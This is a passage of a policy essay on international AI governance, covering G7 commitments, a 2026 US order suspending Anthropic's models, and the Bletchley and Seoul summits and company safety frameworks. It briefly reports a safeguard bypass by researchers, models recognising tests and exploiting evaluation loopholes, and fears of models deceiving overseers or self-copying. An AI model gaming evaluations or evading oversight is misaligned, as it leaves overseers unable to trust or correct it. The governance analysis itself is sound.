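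Participation is also uneven. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports that 34 members attended the Tokyo meeting in March and that nine of them sent ministers. Brazil came as an observer. Only the governments of Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand lead projects under the action plan. Companies and other organisations lead most of the rest, and some of them listed things they were already doing. Anthropic's entry, for example, describes its existing website of safety results.

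A few of the projects could matter more. Singapore and Japan are comparing the code with Southeast Asian governments' own AI guide, and Thailand is co-hosting a workshop to collect the region's views on an OECD policy toolkit. Such projects let a Friends Group member influence how its neighbours apply the code, but not its content.

### Kananaskis and the record on digital promises

Canada hosted the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June. Leaders made a record 70 commitments on AI, quantum computing and other digital technology, and just over two-thirds of them concerned AI, according to Scott in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. Scott works with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tracks the G7's commitments. Bitter (2026), also from the group, calculated in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the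 Digital Future of the G7* that digital subjects made up 47 percent of all the leaders' commitments that year.

Much of the work that followed was about using AI, including a plan on AI and energy and a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI. Before industry and digital ministers met in Montreal that December, the G7 Research Group (2025) noted that their agenda was industrial competitiveness and a resilient digital economy.

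G7 members have kept their digital commitments about as well as their others. The research group has assessed 22 of the 332 digital commitments made at G7 summits, and Scott, in *G7 France*, puts average compliance at 74 percent, against 78 percent across all subjects. Compliance was 97 percent for commitments made in 2023, 94 percent for 2024 and 83 percent for 2025 as of that December. The United Kingdom scored highest at 90 percent, followed by the EU at 88 and Canada at 86. The United States, France and Germany each scored 76. Japan and Italy, which did most to create the Hiroshima Process and its reporting framework, scored lowest at 71 and 51.

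These figures slightly overstate the G7's record. A government counts as compliant if it takes the action it promised, whether or not that action makes AI safer, and the group assessed fewer than one in fifteen of the commitments.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations working on cyber defence could use it. On 12 June, three days before the G7 leaders were due to meet at Évian-les-Bains in France, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national.

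Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

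The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models that were already public could find the same vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for Britain or any other ally.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The clearance covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI announced the same day that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved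 partners, at the administration's request. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

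### Lunch at Évian

France had already planned a working lunch on AI for 17 June, the last day of the summit. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) describes it as only the second formal summit session between G7 leaders and business executives, after a meeting with internet companies at Deauville in 2011. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and executives from Meta and Salesforce attended. The heads of smaller firms from the other G7 countries, such as Mistral AI and Cohere, and of India's Sarvam AI also came. Bitter sees the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on American companies.

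President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might turn it off at any moment. The National (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to American interests more gently, saying that European and American banks are connected, so both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models.

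The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

Fable 5 returned two weeks later, but there is little sign that the G7 caused this. American officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, and both Anthropic and Lutnick attributed the outcome to work between the company and the government. The meaning of "trusted partners" also changed. At Évian it referred to a way for foreigners to gain access, but nine days later the first partners Washington approved were American.

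The executives made their own proposal on standards. Altman called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", give impartial analysis of what models can do and help governments cooperate. He told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued in a Brookings article (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' proposal but involve governments and civil society in writing the standards and make them enforceable. Without those changes, developers could set the tests they have to pass.

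Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, summed up the mood afterwards: "I think the consensus was we need something". What the leaders actually agreed was modest:

- Finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts would assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.
- Members would share data and impartial evaluations and work towards common standards for assessing models.
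- An existing G7 group of cyber experts would improve the exchange of information "as appropriate".
- Companies' AI products should suit the age of their users, and governments would coordinate against AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children.

They did not create the forum that Altman wanted. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that their texts also did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Less than three weeks earlier, the digital ministers had praised the revised reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" in a declaration (G7, 2026). They had also promised talks with the OECD and members of an international network of AI testing bodies on making different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

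### Writing rules for outsiders

Critics object that the G7 is a club of rich countries that writes rules for everyone else. The Friends Group is good evidence for this, since most of its members support a code they had no part in drafting and can't amend. Guests at G7 summits are in a similar position. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in preparations for Évian and in some of its sessions. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, argues that this gave them substantive influence on subjects such as supply chains and digital governance, but concedes that the arrangement raises serious questions about legitimacy and representation. Bitter adds that a framework without China has a weak claim to be universal.

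The argument for a small group like the G7 is that its members can agree. They wrote the code in about five months, and they included the United States, home to most of the companies it was meant for. Several of those companies later reported under it. The G7 Research Group goes further and maintains that AI governance at the highest level depends on the G7. The critics are right about who wrote the code, but "rules" is a strong word for it, because it doesn't bind countries that dislike it and those outside the G7 lose very little by rejecting it.

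The G7's small size did not much help members other than the United States in June 2026. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that they were "quite annoyed and upset" by the American order, but they learned of it too late to do anything except complain. In the same article, Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations saw little room for the rest of the G7 to drive events while the United States and China lead in AI. The G7 reaches agreement quickly when the United States, its strongest member, wants one. In 2027 the United States will also hold the presidency, and it can decide how much of the Hiroshima Process stays on the agenda.

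## Bletchley Park 2023 and the International AI Safety Report

Days after the G7 finished its code of conduct, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit brought together a wider group than the G7, including both the United States and China.

### Why Britain called a summit

A House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in 2018, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Nothing came of the idea until after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and helped bring about a summit that would discuss their companies' models by arguing that Britain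 could lead one. Sunak announced it the following month.

Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", but had no plans to regulate frontier developers there. Shortly before the summit, he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He was also counting on technology companies for economic growth.

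A summit suited Britain's position. Ritchie and colleagues note that the country lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power over its market and China's economic weight. But it had Google DeepMind's headquarters, good researchers and a prime minister with contacts in Silicon Valley, which was enough to get people to come.

### A short guest list, and the argument over China

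The UK government listed 28 countries and the EU as endorsing the summit's declaration. The 28 included every G7 country and 15 of the 19 countries in the G20, along with smaller states from several regions. Argentina, Russia and South Africa were not among them. Mexico's position is unclear because it appears in one official list of the countries represented but not in the list attached to the declaration.

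The difficult choice was whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed it, while his team thought any agreement without China would mean far less. The organisers also did not know whether Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the declaration. Sunak's team was probably right, because a text on frontier AI that one of the two leading states had not endorsed would have looked much like the G7's code.

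Other critics thought the list was too short and too friendly to industry. In an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts called it a "missed opportunity" and complained that a few large companies had seats while the workers and communities most affected by AI did not. The organisers had wanted only about 100 people at the meeting so that the discussion would stay focused.

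Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies extreme risks from AI, gives a fuller defence of that focus in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. He argues that the UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on AI's wider effects on society, and that Bletchley complemented them by concentrating on the most advanced systems. This is a good reason to narrow the agenda but a weaker reason to limit the guest list, because a catastrophe that crossed borders would also harm the 165 UN members that were not there.

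### What the Bletchley Declaration covers

The governments warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People could misuse a model on purpose, or a model could behave in ways its developers did not intend and could not control. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned disinformation. They said part of the danger is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict.

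Ritchie and colleagues call the Bletchley Declaration the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global AI risk. The United States and China had already accepted the same general principles at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka. At Bletchley, they jointly acknowledged for the first time that the most capable models might cause a catastrophe.

The signatories agreed to:

- identify the risks they have in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
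- develop their own policies according to risk, including more openness from developers, better ways to evaluate models and more expertise inside government;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The governments also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but they did not require any test. They did not name a capability that should make a developer stop, or a body to check on developers. The declaration does not mention military AI, the release of model weights or the supply of computing power. Signatories could vary their approach according to "national circumstances", which probably made it easier for China and the United States to agree.

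That same week, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of AI systems more advanced than any that then existed to report their training runs and safety tests. Unlike the Declaration, the order had legal force, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In Britain, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, responded to the Declaration by calling for binding requirements. Labour won the 2024 election after promising such requirements for the few companies building the most powerful models. As of August 2026 the government had not introduced compulsory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not rule out a law.

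### What Global Majority countries obtained

Apart from China, the Global Majority countries that endorsed the Declaration included Brazil and Chile in Latin America; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only three of Africa's 54 countries to do so; and India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates in Asia.

The Declaration's signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and mentioned the need to bridge the digital divide. But no government promised money, equipment or training. On the second day, a smaller group said it would "look to support" safety testing in developing countries, "as appropriate".

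Seats on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report have lasted longer. All eleven countries still had a nominee there in 2026.

### The understanding on testing

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records the main result of the second day. Ten countries and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The group of countries did not include China, India or any African or Latin American country.

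Sunak presented the testing agreement as a change in who judges whether a model is safe. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), he said that only the developers had tested new models until then, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". The participants agreed that models should be tested for dangers to national security, public safety and society, both before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testers, develop shared methods and pass results to other countries where a model would be available, if they could do so securely.

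The commitments were much weaker than Sunak's description. No company promised to give a specific government a model by a specific time. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A country where people only used a model remained responsible for protecting its citizens but gained no right to examine the model first. Nearly all the companies were American, so the main role went to the United States, even though Britain had organised the meeting.

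### What became of it

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the summit. The institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced systems before release. Two months later *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had given it early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta complained about companies having to satisfy every jurisdiction separately, and said his company's main relationship was with the American institute.

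The British institute's access to models improved, though unevenly. Clark praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup" and for starting large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it access. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access first. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had shared their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary". By July he was telling Parliament that the institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

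Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to let the British and American governments test their models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. By May 2026 the American testing body had completed more than 40 assessments, and every major American developer was taking part voluntarily (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, 2026).

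Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The British government replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

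Later that month it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before the British did, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic withheld a second model within the month (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the administration dropped its request that developers withhold models from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. Narayan said that testing before release would continue.

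The 2023 understanding never gave Britain a right to access American models, so nobody had broken it, and the British government had no legal means of insisting on access. The institute gained access by being useful to developers, but for a few weeks they gave more weight to a request from the White House.

### A report that governments advise on but cannot edit

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries represented also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) sets out its terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report and provided staff to support him. The report would summarise existing research without producing new findings or making policy recommendations. Countries at the summit and other partners would each put someone on an Expert Advisory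 Panel.

The report is now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain how they produced the latest edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote drafts, and outside specialists commented on individual parts.
2. The team combined the parts and sent them to the national nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations.
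3. The writers considered the comments and decided which of them to accept.

The nominees could give "technical feedback only". The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio took final responsibility. By contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line. That process is slow and lets governments dilute the summary, but they find it hard to disown afterwards. Governments cannot weaken Bengio's report in this way, but they do not have to accept its contents either.

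Nominees therefore advised the writers, who came overwhelmingly from rich countries. Among the writers who listed an employer, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, worked for one outside Europe and North America. The senior advisers included researchers at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. Most Global Majority countries took part by commenting on a draft written elsewhere.

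Britain's influence is easier to see because it commissioned the report, owns the copyright and runs the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The report depends heavily on the British government's continued support, though this doesn't mean that British officials control the findings.

### The editions of 2025 and 2026

Bengio's team presented an interim version of the International AI Safety Report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and published the first full edition in January 2025. Ali (2025) reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations contributed. The report's subjects range from biological weapons to copyright and environmental damage.

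Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had started to publish shorter "Key Updates" because a year between editions was too long. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, in November, covered ways to manage those risks. It reported that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

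The second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment were no longer main subjects. The narrower scope is closer to what governments asked for at Bletchley, but it leaves out some harms that people already experience. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

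The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This bears directly on the understanding on testing, because even a government with early access to every model might miss such an ability.

The International AI Safety Report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may already have happened. The report is meant to inform that choice, which it leaves to governments.

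Bengio and colleagues state that 29 nations, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The 29 were Mexico, New Zealand and every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except the United States. The US government had backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but it declined to support the final version. Bengio confirmed the decision, which the Commerce Department did not explain.

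The refusal had little practical effect, because American academics helped write the report and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. It matters more politically, because a report meant to give governments a common view of the risks no longer has American backing.

### Do governments use the report?

Some evidence suggests that governments take notice of the International AI Safety Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) republishes the report's main findings and names Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, so some of the experience gained since Bletchley has probably passed to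 a body that serves every UN member.

Attention to the International AI Safety Report can also be brief. Its first full edition appeared only weeks before the Paris summit in February 2025, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers relegated discussion of it to "a back room".

None of this is a law, budget or testing rule that a government adopted because of the report. Such an effect would be hard to trace even if it existed, because the report makes no recommendations that a government could accept or reject, and officials who read it will also have read the developers' own publications and their national institute's research. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that he did not expect treaties at the New Delhi summit, but that coordination between countries "can be informal".

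## Seoul 2024 and the promises made by AI companies

Britain and South Korea hosted a smaller follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments produced two new texts, but the most important result was a promise by sixteen AI companies to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded that limit. Few other results of these forums are specific enough for outsiders to check.

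### What leaders and ministers signed

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. The leaders' declaration was adopted by the seven G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, the same governments that had joined the testing understanding at Bletchley Park. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and agreed in an annex to link their AI safety institutes. They backed the G7's code of conduct but used only the word "note" for the companies' promises. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, contains the full texts.

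Ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU adopted their statement. Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, China and Ireland were missing.

The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris.

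That plan achieved little. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that the Paris summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. According to RUSI, presentations on company safety frameworks were held in hotels around the city, outside the official programme. Companies had to set the thresholds themselves.

China's absence from both texts was partly the hosts' choice. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. A Chinese delegation attended, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but the ministry does not list China among the countries that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul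 summit* (2024) also reports that China was present but not part of the agreement.

### What South Korea wanted

Yoon wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, after the United States and China. A summit about safety alone would have done little for that ambition. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) describes a joint article on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity" that Yoon and Sunak published before the meeting. All three themes went into the official texts.

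South Korea also got a more specific industrial interest into the ministers' statement, which encourages companies to use low-power AI chips. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* describes energy-efficient AI and semiconductors as part of South Korea's vision. Fourteen companies agreed to a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on developing AI responsibly and sharing its benefits. The foundation adds that South Korea was cautiously trying to keep China involved. It says Chinese representatives signed the ministers' statement, but China is not on the official list of signatories.

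Critics complained that the extra subjects diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS thinks the complaint had some merit. The additions did little damage in Seoul, because the ministers were so specific about severe risks, but the wider agenda made it easier for the next host to treat safety as one subject among several.

### Eight promises

The companies' text is called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI laws and policies, sets out eight numbered promises. Each company would:

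1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of its safeguards and of tests by outsiders;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, monitor how close its models are to them, explain how it chose them and give specific examples;
3. explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
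4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, continue only if the remaining risk would be below it, and otherwise not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this, and take account of new science and standards;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company, and keep its internal governance under review;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government;
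8. explain what part, if any, governments, researchers and the public play in checking its models and its compliance.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these promises.

The fourth promise goes well beyond the G7's code, which sets no point at which a company should stop. But each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A note to the text adds a useful condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

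The companies' commitments give governments a narrow role. They refer repeatedly to "home governments", meaning the government of the country where a company is headquartered. Most signatories are headquartered in the United States, so the US government had the main role, as it had under the understanding on testing reached at Bletchley Park.

### Who signed, and who published

Nine of the original sixteen companies were American. Four more companies joined later. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the companies that have published a framework. The table follows that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

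| Country | Published a framework | Did not publish one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

Two of the companies in the right-hand column, IBM and Samsung, did publish something. IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

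The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories against the Paris deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. The last group probably consists of the six original signatories that have no framework on METR's list. If so, the other ten had published a framework in some form by the deadline.

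By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the number was the same when METR updated the study that December. The twelve included nine of the eleven American signatories but only three of the nine from other countries. Some of the rest may think they don't have to publish a policy, since the promises apply only to frontier models. That excuse is not very good, because they signed anyway and the deadline had no exception for firms that fell behind.

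Even so, the summit probably changed what some companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the meeting, so the summit did not prompt those. The other nine came afterwards, and several companies published in the last days before the deadline, which is hard to explain without the promise they had made.

### How reviewers grade the frameworks

Having a framework is only weak evidence that it would stop a dangerous model. SaferAI, which had helped to design the G7's reporting framework, evaluated all twelve safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is in charge. The researchers gave a quotation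 and a reason for each score so that others could check their judgement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do much better using existing practices.

The worst gaps are in the promises that made Seoul distinctive. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

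Stelling and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their study. They graded what companies had written down, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. Young industries also tend to do badly against standards that aviation took decades to develop. But a company that wants outsiders to trust its promise has to write it clearly enough for them to check.

The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven outside experts, who could weight the evidence as they liked, gave the companies letter grades in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute then averaged the grades.

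Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) received a D- and Mistral an F, and neither had published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had not published one either.

These grades look more favourable than SaferAI's percentages, but the two reviews use different scales, and both rank Anthropic first. The index partly reflects the institute's own views. For example, one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, though this does not count towards the grade for frameworks.

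The reviewers were most worried by their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic, which both reviews rank first, shows how this happened. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. A revised version in October 2024 included a threshold that a model would reach if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would then have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. This is close to what the second, third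 and fourth Seoul promises require.

The threshold's first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached it. The company released the model with the stricter safeguards, accepting the extra cost and inconvenience without waiting for proof. The system worked roughly as intended at Seoul, but Anthropic did not have to face the harder case, in which it has no adequate safeguards and must give up the model.

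According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, released in February 2026, replaced binding commitments with what the company called "recommendations for industry-wide safety", which it does not promise to follow alone. Under that version, Anthropic would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on competitors. The company has since revised the policy further, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as the latest.

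It is debatable whether Anthropic's revision broke the Seoul promise. The fourth promise has no exception for what competitors do, but the opening of the text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, so Anthropic could defend the revision as permitted. A reader who took the 2024 text literally would still conclude that the company had withdrawn something important.

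The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that others could verify. The index's reviewers replied that standards will fall across the industry if every developer waits for the others.

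The reviewers' objection is serious because Seoul was already an attempt to get competitors to make the same promise at the same time. But the companies could not verify each other's conduct, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised nothing. Anthropic's worry about competitors was therefore reasonable, even though its response weakened the joint promise.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic chose on its own to restrict access to its Mythos system, which could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. When the US government wanted Fable 5 taken offline that June, it used export-control law, and the Seoul commitments played no visible part.

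### How the promises entered law

Parts of the Seoul text are now legal duties in some places. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Since August 2025, these developers have been able to show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The Code also keeps the core of the fourth Seoul promise, since signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

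Companies must comply with the Act, and signing the Code is a voluntary way to show that they do. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on the Code from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Because Mistral signed, it may have to show officials a framework it has never published.

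California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models that they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. As an awkward side effect, a company that writes a more precise framework makes its own violations easier to prove.

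Lawmakers also added duties that were much weaker or absent in Seoul, where companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information. Under the EU's Code, signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. California allows fifteen days for the most serious safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Both states require disclosure within a day if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

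### Whether voluntary promises helped or delayed the law

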